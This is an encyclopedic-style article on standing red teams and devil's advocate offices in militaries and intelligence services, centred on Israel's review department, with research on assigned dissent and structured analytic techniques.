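# Standing red teams and devil's advocate offices in militaries and intelligence services

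## What standing red teams and devil's advocate offices are

A standing red team is a permanent group within a military or intelligence service that challenges its own side's plans and assumptions. A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the counter-argument. One office can do both.

Services create these bodies because a staff rarely criticises itself well. Micah Zenko, who wrote a book on red teams, explained why in *Red Team*, a recorded Council on Foreign Relations conversation. Officers in a headquarters work side by side for 16 to 20 hours a day towards one objective, and whoever raises a doubt is challenging everyone in the room. Commanders therefore give the job of criticism to someone else.

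Israeli military intelligence has had a review department (*mahleket habakara* in Hebrew), nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra ("the opposite is likely"), since the aftermath of the surprise attack of October 1973. The US Army ran a school for red team officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, from 2004 to 2021. In Britain, the Secretary of State's Office of Net Assessment and Challenge advises the defence secretary directly, according to Modern Civil Service's *Skills* (2023), a government blog post.

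Sources disagree about whether red teams should be permanent. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) defines a red team by its purpose, rigorously challenging an organisation's plans, ideas and assumptions, and recommends assembling one for each project. Because formal teams take time and people to set up, the ministry puts more weight on teaching everyone quick habits of self-criticism, which it calls a "red team mindset". *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate", 2023), a history of the review department by David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza from the Israeli military's publishing house, Maarachot, favours a permanent institution. It argues that nobody can find all of their own blind spots, because people defend their egos and analysts stake their identity on their intellect, and that a culture of review cannot exist without an institution of review.

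A service can also require a procedure for challenging its assessments without setting up an office. Marchio recounts in *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis* (2023) that American intelligence chiefs considered both options after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war and adopted neither.

### Where the names come from

The original devil's advocate was a Catholic canon lawyer whose official title was Promoter of the Faith and whose popular name was *advocatus diaboli*. When the Church considered declaring someone a saint, he argued against the candidate by looking for character flaws, questioning the miracles and searching for gaps in the evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence dates the post to Pope Sixtus V in 1587, but records of a canonisation under Leo X, some seventy years earlier, mention such an officer.

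*Divinus Perfectionis Magister* (John Paul II, 1983) kept the office of Promoter of the Faith, but the duties it lists no longer include opposing the candidate for sainthood. The Promoter chairs the theologians' meeting, votes in it and writes the report on it. He also attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote.

The post of devil's advocate survived the Church's 1983 reform in a weaker form, although Sternberg and his co-authors write in the Maarachot book that the Church closed the office. They also write that an inflation of new saints followed. This is poor evidence for the value of a critic, because the same reform changed the whole procedure, partly to satisfy bishops who wanted a simpler one. The number of saints might well have risen even if the post had not been weakened.

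The term "red team" comes from Cold War gaming. In Western war games, blue stood for the home side and red for the Soviet Union and its allies. In the Sigma games, which officials played at the Pentagon in the 1960s, the Red Team acted as the enemy and at times included separate groups for China, North Vietnam, the Viet Cong and the Soviet Union. The name later spread to groups that question their own side's reasoning without playing an adversary, though it is still used in the older sense too.

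### Other uses of the term

The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, used one label for all of this. The Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003) counts surrogate enemies, devil's advocates and general advisory boards as red teams alike. Standing red teams in the sense used here belong with the devil's advocates. Several other activities share the name:

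- An opposing force fights visiting units in exercises with an enemy's presumed tactics and equipment, as at the US Army's National Training Center.
- A red cell, in British usage, adopts the viewpoint of an adversary and may play that adversary in a wargame. (The CIA's Red Cell, despite its name, writes alternative analysis: explanations or outcomes other than the official judgement.)
- A cyber red team attacks its own side's computer networks to find weaknesses. The British defence ministry hired a company to manage such simulated attacks, as Leonardo's *Hackers, Spies and Saboteurs* (2025) announced.
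- Red teaming of AI models means trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden output, usually with cleverly worded requests. The testers examine how the software behaves, whereas a military red team examines a plan or an assessment.

Wargaming is the easiest of these to confuse with assumption-testing. Gerber (2026), a RAND researcher who served on US Central Command's red team in 2012–2013, distinguishes the two in *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?*. A wargame tests a plan against the enemy's possible moves and so finds faults in execution, while a red team questions the beliefs behind the plan. If the planners and the wargame's designers both wrongly believe that an allied army will hold a city, the plan can succeed in every round of the game.

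The confusion has practical consequences. Armed Forces Journal's *Don't box in the red team* (2012) warned that independent red teams would disappear if US joint doctrine described red teaming mainly as a way to emulate an operating environment and its people. Gerber says many American commands later kept their red cells and dropped the teams that examined the commands' own reasoning, but blames this more on dislike of criticism and a lack of time and money than on vocabulary.

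### Four starting positions

A critic must first decide what position to take on the official argument. Two officers of the Israeli review department distinguished four positions in a 2017 article, and the Maarachot book adopts and extends their scheme. The table applies each position to an invented assessment: "Country A will not close the strait this summer, because its own oil leaves through it."

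| Starting position | Relation to the official argument | What the critic delivers | The strait assessment, criticised this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Opposite | A complete thesis, argued from the general to the particular | "Country A intends to close the strait this summer." The paper collects every sign in favour, such as mines on the move and oil in storage abroad, and omits every sign against. |
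| Shadow assessment | Parallel | A complete thesis, built up from the particulars | After rereading all the same intelligence, the critic gives an honest opinion: closure is unlikely, but Country A will probably seize single tankers. |
| Alternative thinking | Different | A complete thesis, argued from the general to the particular | Nobody has asked about insurers. One drifting mine could make them withdraw cover, and the strait would close without any decision by Country A. |
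| Peer review | Deeper into the same argument | A series of remarks, built up from the particulars | The export figures are sound. The claim about the leaders' intentions rests on one source. "Close" is unclear: would a week of inspections count? |

Only the first position asks critics to write something they may not believe. Sternberg and his co-authors compare the writer to a lawyer who makes the best case for a client, and the decision-maker to the judge who rules on it. Where the shadow assessment differs from the official view, it is authentic dissent, meaning that the critic holds the minority opinion. It also takes more work, because the critic needs to know the material almost as well as the analysts who work on it full time. When the critic and the analysts reach the same conclusion, the decision-maker becomes more confident, perhaps too confident, since both have read the same intelligence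 and share its gaps.

Alternative thinking is aimed at gaps in an intelligence service's knowledge, including knowledge that the service holds in pieces but has never put together, and matters on which nobody has noticed that information is missing. Peer review stays closest to academic practice. According to the Israeli paper, organisations call this approach a "red team", though the paper's introduction also uses that term for the Cold War groups that simulated an enemy.

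Whichever position the critic takes, somebody has to state the official argument clearly. Every Ipcha Mistabra paper opens with a short paragraph that sets out the dominant view, though often no existing document contains such a statement. The Maarachot book gives the example of an assessment that the likelihood of war has risen because of a risk of miscalculation. Because the analysts don't specify how likely war has become, they can claim to have foreseen it if it comes, or to have changed Israel's behaviour with their warning if it doesn't. A critic cannot argue against a claim that no event could refute, so the work sometimes begins with reconstructing the real claim from briefings and meetings.

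### Where a critic can enter the planning process

A headquarters turns intelligence into an order in stages. The US Army divides its version into seven steps, but the sequence below is common to most staffs.

1. **Intelligence assessment.** Analysts describe the enemy's forces and likely intentions. A critic can use any of the four positions here, and this is where the Israeli department has mostly worked.
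2. **Analysis of the mission.** The staff works out what its orders require and lists facts and assumptions. An assumption is an uncertain claim that the plan treats as true and would fail without. The UK Ministry of Defence has its red teams ask of each one what evidence supports it, when it might cease to hold and what would have to change if it did, and then rate it "supported", "caveated" or "unsupported".
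3. **Courses of action.** The staff develops several options for the commander. A critic can ask whether they really differ and what option is missing.
4. **Wargaming and comparison.** The staff plays each option against the enemy's probable responses and weighs the results. A critic can attack the reasoning or the scoring.
5. **Decision and order.** The commander chooses, and the staff writes the order. A critic has a last chance before approval, and another whenever events overtake an assumption.

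American Army doctrine puts the red team mainly in the fourth stage of planning. Oren (2026), in *Maximize Your Returns*, argues for trained critics in every stage. The structure of the process supports this argument, because options based on the same list of assumptions all inherit its errors, and comparing them will not reveal those errors. The Defense Science Board found that organisations usually call in red teams too late, after spending heavily on a plan, but it also warned that a heavy-handed review at the start can kill a promising idea.

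AI may soon be used at several of these stages. A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text in response to written instructions. To have the model draft a plan, an officer supplies the mission, the intelligence and the required format, and the model returns courses of action or a complete order, worded like finished staff work. Gerber expects this to make assumption-testing more necessary, because these systems can give confident answers that rest on unchecked assumptions.

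### Independence, access and influence

The existence of an office proves little about its effect. Three properties matter more, and an outsider can look for signs of each.

**Independence** is how far the office chooses its own subjects and conclusions, and how far its staff's careers are safe from the people they criticise. It depends partly on who appoints the head and decides on the head's next promotion, and on whether the criticised department can edit or stop a paper. An officer who expects to return to that department in two years has a reason to soften criticism. The US Navy's programme for finding weaknesses in its own missile submarines, which the Defense Science Board singled out for how long it had lasted, had stable funding and answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's chain of management. Even a formally protected team can lose its independence if it tries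 to guess what its sponsor wants to hear.

Protection by one powerful patron is fragile too. INSS's history of the Israeli department, *Intelligence Supervision* (2024), found that the department's effectiveness rose and fell with the intelligence chief's trust in its head, according to a review by Kobi Michael. This is a judgement by insiders, not a statistical result, but it suggests that an office can be safe from the analysts and still depend wholly on their superior.

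**Access** covers what the office may see and whom it may address without permission. Staff who read only finished reports cannot tell what the analysts left out, so signs of access include seeing raw intelligence and early drafts and attending the meetings where views form. The distribution list matters as much, because a memo that goes straight to the commander or minister has a different standing from one that the head of research must approve first.

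**Influence** is whether the work changes an assessment, a plan or a decision, or at least obliges someone to answer it. Gerber suggests testing this by asking whether commanders must hear the findings before they decide, and whether planners must record their reasons for rejecting an alternative. The findings need not always be accepted, since a critic who always prevailed would in effect be doing the planning. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that perfunctory devil's advocacy does harm, because it leaves planners more confident in a flawed plan that they believe has passed a test.

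Michael also reports that the Israeli authors judge the office by whether it makes analysts compete and sharpen their arguments, not by how often it is right. That is a fair reply to anyone who expects a devil's advocate to predict the future. But without evidence such as drafts that changed or assumptions that analysts had to defend, an office could claim to have met this standard after any disaster.

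An office's independence can conflict with its access to analysts. According to the Maarachot book, a confrontational office that gathers hints in corridors and publishes without warning keeps its independence and gets attention, but analysts stop inviting it to their discussions, and its papers then miss facts. An office that works through its draft findings with analysts keeps its access but risks being won over by the much larger research body. Cooperation also hides the office's influence, because analysts who quietly accept a criticism in a draft leave no reply to count.

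## Theory and experiments on assigned dissent

### The case for assigning someone to disagree

*How to improve group decision making* (Jarrett, 2009) summarised a meta-analysis of 72 studies, covering 4,795 groups and more than 17,000 people, which found that groups spent most of their time discussing information their members already shared. This does most harm when each person holds one clue and only the combination reveals the best option, a situation psychologists call a hidden profile. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that teams in this situation usually fail to bring out the separate clues and so decide badly. Intelligence work often looks like this, with intercepted messages at one desk and satellite photographs at another.

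Disagreement helps bring out such clues. Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey found in 2002 that teams made better decisions when their members disagreed before the discussion began, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003). Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who has long studied dissent, explains part of the reason in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. A majority draws its power from being unanimous, so one dissenter frees the others to think for themselves, even if the dissenter is wrong.

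A commander cannot order anyone to hold a different opinion, but when the whole staff agrees, the nearest substitute is to order someone to argue for one. In a 2025 article on devil's advocacy within organisations, David Ellerman compares this with other settings where people insist on hearing a second side. Ellerman writes that a judge must not send a case to the jury before both parties have argued it, and that a patient should not have surgery without a second opinion. The courtroom comparison somewhat overstates the devil's advocate's influence, since a jury has to hear the defence and then give a verdict, while a general does not have to hear the devil's advocate or rule on the argument.

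*Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (Shlaim, 1976), a study of the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, discusses the psychologist Joseph de Rivera's proposal that an organisation should always assign a group to make the opposition case. Its members would be competent insiders who had access to the leaders and their trust. They would present their case at regular intervals, and the leaders would give enough feedback to prove that they had understood it. The group could also require the leaders to state the assumptions behind their policy. These conditions would give the group access and some influence, but little independence, because it would depend on the leaders' trust.

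Marchio reports that Richard Shryock, who led several American inquiries into intelligence failures in the 1970s, wanted a challenger mainly to help the analysts, and considered dissenting papers for policymakers secondary. Analysts had preconceptions, reinforced one another's views, and were immersed in the daily flow of reports. Shryock therefore wanted a critic who did not read all the current intelligence, and thought a different perspective mattered more than detailed knowledge. A critic who reads everything the analysts read may come to think as they do. Shryock's view conflicts with the usual advice to give a review office access to everything.

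These proposals rely on two mechanisms. An office's decision to dissent may serve as a warning, if it dissents more often when the official view is wrong. Alternatively, its arguments may make people think harder, however often it dissents and whether or not it is right. Much of the theoretical criticism concerns the value of dissent as a warning, while most of the experiments measure the effect of the arguments.

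### Betts's objection

The American political scientist Richard Betts made the best-known case against relying on such offices in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). He argued that no reorganisation can prevent strategic intelligence failures, because the evidence is ambiguous, reforms lapse after a few quiet years, and leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. He therefore blamed the major failures mainly on the psychology of leaders. He listed devil's advocacy among the popular remedies that are either impractical, because leaders lack the time, or create new problems while solving old ones.

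On this view, a permanent office faces a dilemma. If leaders know that it argues the opposite because that is its job, they learn to hear it out and carry on as before, and the dissent becomes a formality. If they take it seriously, it will raise alarms about attacks that never come, and each false alarm costs money and reduces trust.

American officials had raised similar worries in 1974, when the intelligence chiefs were considering a devil's advocate office of their own. According to Marchio, some told the staff who drafted the proposal that the role drives people to ever more extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is a role. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with a contrary view that the analysts had no grounds for accepting, and whether they should simply worry about it. George Carver, who supervised the drafting of national estimates, wrote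 that majorities are sometimes wrong but it was rash to assume they are "invariably wrong".

Sincere dissent can also be treated as if it were assigned. George Ball, the US under secretary of state, argued against escalation in Vietnam from 1964 onwards. His colleagues praised him as their devil's advocate, listened, and discounted his argument as part of the routine. In 1968 James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy in the White House, described this as the "domestication" of doubters.

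A later American case suggests that a formal post offers limited protection. Bordin, a behavioural scientist on a US military red team, wrote a report called *Crisis of Trust* that contradicted accepted interpretations of counterinsurgency doctrine. According to *Ritualizing Dissent* (Discover Society, 2020), Bordin said that the military ignored the report and that he came under attack for writing it. This is only his own account, so it cannot settle whether the military had good reasons for rejecting the work.

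Betts mentions in a footnote that even as a junior member of the National Security Council staff he never managed to read all the analyses relevant to his work. Ministers have less time, and an office of dissent gives them more to read.

*Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) similarly emphasizes the role of leaders. It attributes the Israeli surprise of October 2023 partly to civilian leaders' priorities, which reinforced the military's prevailing concept when the two agreed and overrode estimates of a high probability of war when they did not. If that is right, better dissent inside military intelligence would have had a limited effect on what the government did.

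The main alternative to appointing a critic is a fair debate between people who already disagree. In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, George (1972) proposed that the executive make sure every serious option has an advocate, support advocates who have fewer resources, and watch for breakdowns in the debate. Betts doubted that anyone could deliberately equalise influence or bargaining skill. Where multiple advocacy did work, he added, it would strengthen mistaken arguments along with correct ones, and a leader without expertise would have to judge between experts.

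George and Eric Stern reviewed three decades of research on both ideas in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002). They concluded that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but is very hard to put into practice. Multiple advocacy had helped to uncover avoidable errors, but governments had applied it so unevenly that its effect was hard to judge. Betts never said that organisations should stop trying. In a later book, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *In Print* (2007), he favoured small reforms over radical ones because improving one part of an intelligence system tends to damage another.

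### What a dissent is worth

To illustrate the dilemma with invented numbers, suppose a military intelligence service often judges an attack unlikely, and an attack follows 5% of these assessments anyway. The chance of attack is therefore 5% before a leader hears from the review office.

If the office dissents from every assessment, as in the ritual Betts describes, its dissent doesn't help the leader tell dangerous cases from harmless ones, and the chance of attack stays at 5%. The leader may still learn something from the arguments in the office's paper, but not from the fact that the office wrote one.

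Now suppose that the office chooses its cases. It dissents in 60% of the cases where an attack is coming and in 10% of those where it is not. Out of 1,000 assessments, 50 precede an attack and 950 do not. The office dissents 30 times in the first group and 95 times in the second, or 125 times in all. The chance of attack, given that the office has dissented, is:

(0.05 × 0.60) ÷ (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.03 ÷ 0.125 = 24%

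The dissent raises the leader's estimate of the probability of an attack almost fivefold, yet 95 of the 125 warnings, about three in four, are false. Quiet cases are so much more common than attacks that even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are correct warnings. The office also misses 20 of the 50 attacks.

The table adds two variants of the selective office, one with half the false alarms and one that detects more attacks.

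| Office | Dissents when an attack is coming | Dissents when no attack is coming | Chance of attack after a dissent | Share of dissents that are false | Chance of attack when the office stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dissents | 100% | 100% | 5% | 95% | Never silent |
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 24% | 76% | 2.3% |
| Selective, fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 39% | 61% | 2.2% |
| Selective, more detections | 90% | 10% | 32% | 68% | 0.6% |

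Halving false alarms raises the value of each warning more than increasing detection from 60% to 90% does. An office worried about its reputation would therefore rather keep quiet in doubtful cases. But that caution may harm the country, because the office would miss 20 attacks in 50, while one with 90% detection would miss only 5.

Credibility erodes faster than these percentages suggest, because leaders see only a handful of cases, not 1,000. The first three warnings from the original selective office have a 44% chance of all being false (0.76 × 0.76 × 0.76). A leader might start out thinking it equally likely that the office is as good as described or that it issues the same number of warnings at random. After three false alarms, the leader should put the chance that the office is any good at only 34%. A fourth warning would then raise the leader's estimate of the chance of attack from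 5% to about 11%, instead of 24%. A leader who reasons correctly can therefore still lose more than half the value of a useful office.

In May 1973, David Elazar, the Israeli chief of staff, took the threat of war more seriously than the intelligence officers did, and no war came. Betts heard from the historian Michael Handel that Elazar complained he could not argue effectively against those officers afterwards. When he was right about the threat in October, he could not persuade his colleagues. The story is second-hand, but it shows that even a chief of staff can lose credibility after a false alarm.

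The enemy also contributes to the problem. Anwar Sadat, Egypt's president, declared 1971 "the Year of Decision" for war with Israel and then did nothing, and he repeated his threats in 1972. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel Military Intelligence*, Israeli intelligence thought he was crying wolf by the autumn of 1973. Grabo's *Warning Intelligence* lists a "cry-wolf syndrome" among the hazards of warning analysis. If a review office reacts to every enemy mobilisation, the enemy can discredit it by mobilising without attacking.

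Even the count of false alarms is unreliable. If a warning leads an army to mobilise and the attacker then calls off the attack because it has lost surprise, the warning looks wrong. Shlaim pointed out that successful intelligence may discredit itself in this way. Leaders can seldom tell this from an ordinary false alarm, so the record will usually make the office look somewhat worse than it is.

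Still, a warning that is wrong three times out of four may be worth having. If a precaution such as calling up reservists would prevent the damage of a surprise attack, it is worth doing whenever the expected damage exceeds the cost. At a 5% chance of attack, the damage must exceed 20 times the cost; at 24%, about four times is enough. The warning should change the decision for every precaution between those two limits. A single dissent may justify small steps, such as moving a reconnaissance aircraft or rereading an old report, even if it does not justify full mobilisation. Betts's dilemma is most severe when a leader's only choices are to ignore the office or go to a war footing.

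American officials reached a related answer without calculating it. According to Marchio, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, who inherited the proposal for a devil's advocate, suggested in February 1975 that the service should normally appoint one only for a paper of unusual importance, a plainly controversial judgement, or an estimate that would do serious harm if it were wrong. Under Wilson's rule, cases are chosen mainly by the damage an error would do, which makes false alarms easier to justify but no less frequent. To reduce their number, the critics would also need some skill in telling weak assessments from strong ones.

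### Experiments with assigned critics

Betts's argument is weaker if an office helps mainly by making others think. Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security* takes the hopeful view that dissent prompts people to consider alternatives even when the dissent is wrong. Management researchers have tested this since the 1970s, usually by asking people to solve a business problem under different rules.

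The experiments compare four procedures. Under devil's advocacy, one person or subgroup attacks a proposed plan without having to offer an alternative. Under dialectical inquiry, two sides argue for opposing plans built on opposite assumptions. Under the expert approach, the decision-makers receive a recommendation without organised criticism. Under the consensus approach, the group talks until it agrees.

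According to De Dreu and Weingart's summary, Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, Valacich and Schwenk compared groups meeting in person with groups working through computers. They interpreted earlier research as favouring both devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry over the expert approach. This is reasonable evidence that an organised attack on a plan is better than none, but an expert's unchallenged recommendation is a weak baseline. Many headquarters already have some informal debate, so the consensus group is the closer comparison.

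David Schweiger and colleagues made that comparison twice. In 1986, working with business students, they found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and assumptions than consensus groups. Members of the consensus groups, however, were happier, accepted the decision more readily and were keener to keep working together. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers who did strategic planning in their jobs. The conflict methods again led to better decisions than consensus, and with practice the groups did better and needed shorter meetings.

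The second experiment is more useful for judging a permanent office because its participants were working managers who repeated the procedure. The effect persisted after the novelty had worn off. The unhappiness in the first experiment also matters because analysts, unlike students in a laboratory, can shut out a critic they resent.

It is less clear which conflict method works better. Schweiger's students produced better assumptions under dialectical inquiry. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found the reverse with 25 groups working on a complicated planning task. The devil's advocate groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. The experiment also divided groups by how complex their members' thinking was, leaving only about six for each combination, and differences between samples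 that small can easily arise by chance.

Older doubts concern the methods themselves. In many early experiments, participants had to predict a number from several imperfect clues and received conflicting advice about how to weigh them. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order of the advice could affect the result. They questioned whether such experiments had represented either method properly. Giving planners a page of contrary advice is different from arguing with them face to face, so an average that pools results from both may not accurately describe the effect of either.

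### Assigned and authentic dissent

These experiments show that an assigned critic can be better than no critic. Nemeth and her colleagues asked how such a critic compares with someone who really disagrees.

In one of their 2001 experiments, each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments attributed to three other people, which the experimenters had written beforehand. The participant learned that two of the others shared her preference for a low award. The third, person B, either agreed or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that this was B's real opinion, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) notes that B's arguments were identical in both versions. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted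 these thoughts and separated the participants' own ideas from paraphrases of what they had read.

The devil's advocate and the authentic dissenter used the same words, so any difference in their effects must have come from what participants believed about the speaker. The devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of further support for their original view, while authentic dissent prompted more thinking in other directions. Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist that people cannot really argue with someone who is pretending.

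A second experiment from the same year tested whether an organisation could make devil's advocates more effective by appointing critics who believe what they argue. It compared an authentic minority with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The researchers measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants proposed, which is closer to what a planner needs than a list of thoughts. The authentic minority did better than all three devil's advocates.

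The critic who agreed with the assigned position most resembles a good officer in a review department, and even that critic did worse than an ordinary dissenter. The assignment itself seems to weaken the argument, much as it did for George Ball. This does not show that assigned critics are useless or harmful. The experiment compared assigned dissent with ordinary dissent, and a service whose analysts all agree has only assigned dissent available.

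Playing the role can also be unpleasant. Popular Science's *Does playing devil's advocate do more harm than good?* describes a 2014 experiment by Jamieson and colleagues in which people assigned to give others negative feedback felt a threat to their self-esteem and sense of belonging. They became too conciliatory and often apologised. Those who received the feedback fared worse and felt bullied. A permanent office may soften the effects on its members, since they have colleagues in the same position and get used to the work, but it does nothing for the people they criticise.

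Dutch military intelligence has used research on authentic dissent to guide its own devil's advocate. In *The Devil's Advocate within Dutch Military Intelligence*, Claver equates authentic dissent with genuine criticism based on thorough investigation, and warns that too much opposition causes "contrarian fatigue". This differs slightly from Nemeth's experiments, where dissent was authentic if the speaker held the opinion without being asked to, regardless of how much they had investigated. Claver's practical advice is still sensible, because an office that studies the evidence first and criticises only where it has found a fault will usually believe what it writes. It will also dissent less often, and so raise fewer false alarms.

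### Tests of the techniques that red teams teach

Red teams also teach analysts to criticise their own work, using written procedures that intelligence services call structured analytic techniques. Researchers have tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) more than most of these techniques. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a matrix and items of evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it. ACH is meant to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and believe evidence that fits what one already thinks.

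Dhami et al. (2019) point out that the procedure's results depart from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities used in the example above, when some explanations start out much more likely than others. Suppose the only evidence is a troop movement that is six times as likely before an attack as before an exercise. An analyst using the matrix might mark it as inconsistent with an exercise and rank attack first. But if the probability of attack was 5% beforehand, the movement raises it to only 24%, and an exercise is still more likely. Surprise attacks are rare, so warning analysts often face this situation.

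Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on working intelligence analysts. One group had just been trained in ACH and used it to judge probabilities. Another group from the same cohort had no training and worked however they liked. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their probabilities were less consistent with one another and slightly less accurate. The researchers then reduced the average error by 61% with simple statistics, by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% and averaging them across analysts.

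In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned fifty analysts to use the method or not, and studied their written reasoning. Those trained in it did not follow all the steps, and they were less likely than the others to use information about how common each possibility was to begin with. The evidence on confirmation bias was mixed. American and British official handbooks nevertheless recommend the technique.

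A defender of ACH could fairly object that these tasks were artificial. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, acknowledge that earlier evaluations gave participants numerical evidence and assumed it to be perfectly accurate. They designed a task in which reliability and credibility varied, because real reports come from sources of varying reliability. The objection justifies more testing, but it gives no reason to think that ACH works better on messier evidence.

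Small details of a technique may matter more than its rationale. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) found less confirmation bias among people who saw the explanations in rows and the evidence in columns. They found no such benefit from the standard layout for Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which puts evidence in rows and explanations in columns, and which intelligence services had taught for years before anyone tested it.

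Some evidence also suggests that ACH reduces confirmation bias in novices but not in people with professional experience of analysis. This is plausible because a checklist adds less for someone who has already learned to consider alternatives. It suggests that a red team course may most impress students who are new to analysis. The tests provide little evidence about other common techniques, such as listing a plan's assumptions or imagining that it has failed and asking why. They do show that a procedure that sounds sensible can fail in practice, and that averaging several independent estimates is an easy alternative. A review office could collect such estimates before any meeting where analysts might influence one another.

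### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Random assignment lets an experimenter conclude that the critic caused the difference between groups, which no history of a real office can establish. But the experimental setting leaves out much of what happens in a headquarters.

The largest omission in these experiments is the passage of time. A typical experiment ends after one meeting or a few, before participants can learn to ignore the critic or have past false alarms to remember. Betts's dilemma begins only after that. The middle managers in Schweiger's second experiment did better when they came back, but they had not been through years of warnings that proved wrong, and their procedure made sure the critic was heard every time.

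The experiments also lack differences in rank. Students in a group are equals, and whoever plays the critic loses nothing by doing it well. A major who attacks a plan that the general likes may lose a promotion. Hierarchy could therefore make a real critic milder than an experimental one. It could also make the critic harder to ignore, because a general who protects the critic can require the whole staff to reply, which no student has the authority to do.

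The experiments also score what participants produce, not how a plan fares against an enemy. In the planning studies, judges usually rate a group's recommendations, and in Nemeth's first experiment researchers counted thoughts. A critic who produces more ideas and better-written assumptions has probably helped, but a staff with excellent assumptions can still be surprised.

Studies of working teams are less encouraging than laboratory experiments. In De Dreu and Weingart's meta-analysis, teams with more disagreement about their tasks tended to perform worse and be less satisfied, contrary to what textbooks had taught. This is a correlation, and poor performance may itself cause disagreement. Criticism from a trained person with a defined role also differs from general quarrelling. But the finding is evidence against the assumption that more disagreement is always better.

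A service could answer much of this itself by sending a random half of its draft assessments to the review office, leaving the other half to the normal process, and comparing how much the drafts changed and how accurate they proved. It could measure accuracy on small predictions, such as whether a ceasefire will last the month or a unit will leave its base. These come up often enough to give a result within a few years, while wars are too rare.

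## Israel's review department from 1974 to 2023

### What followed the surprise of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence, known by its Hebrew acronym, Aman, had considered war unlikely until the final hours. Its research department believed that Egypt would not fight before it acquired aircraft able to strike Israeli air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Analysts therefore took the troops massing at the Suez Canal for an exercise. Aman was the only Israeli agency that produced a national estimate, so ministers had no second one to compare it with.

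The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In April 1974 the commissioners recommended an intelligence adviser for the prime minister, a stronger research department in the Foreign Ministry, and a new research unit in the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. They also wanted Aman's assessments to include the views of dissenting analysts.

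Aman founded its review office in 1974 and introduced the "different opinion" memo, in which an analyst can contradict the official assessment in writing. Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza trace the office, the memo and the competing research units to both the war and the commission. The office is less independent than the units because it belongs to the director of Aman, who can enlarge it, move it or ignore it. The Mossad's analysts have their own chief, who gains nothing by agreeing with Aman. Sternberg and his co-authors ask whether a law should instead establish such a body at national level.

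In an audit from the late 1990s, Israel's State Comptroller found that nobody had defined clearly enough what each of the competing research bodies was responsible for, though most subjects the government needed received some coverage. Auditors naturally dislike overlap, but ministers need it to compare two agencies' estimates on the same question.

### How the office works

The office is small, and in the 2000s and 2010s a colonel headed it. When the Arab uprisings began, the head was Colonel Erez Meisel and his deputy was Lieutenant Colonel Victor Israel. Both had worked in intelligence collection as well as analysis. Some heads had held senior posts in the research division, whose work they now had to criticise. Colonel Shlomo Kashi, who took over in 1999, had led one of the "arenas" into which the division divides its work. Such officers know where assessments tend to be weak, but they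 have also worked alongside the people who write them.

Yosef Kuperwasser (2007) described the office favourably in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*. He wrote that its memos go directly to the director of Aman and to all major decision makers. This distribution does not oblige any of them to reply. Kuperwasser had headed the research division, the office's main target, which makes his praise more credible than a member's would be. But he was presenting Israel's reforms as a possible example for the United States, and he wrote that Israel had had no recent intelligence failure comparable to America's over 11 September or Iraq. Only 15 months earlier, Hezbollah had hit an Israeli warship with a missile that the navy did not expect.

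The office may choose a claim to challenge from a written estimate, or a commander may ask it to test one. It can also take an argument from a newspaper, a university or a foreign diplomat, since outsiders sometimes state what insiders assume. With so few staff, it must decide how much to publish. Sternberg and his co-authors warn that analysts stop trusting the office's objectivity if it criticises them too often on one subject. Its papers lose value if it writes about everything, but people forget the office exists if it writes little.

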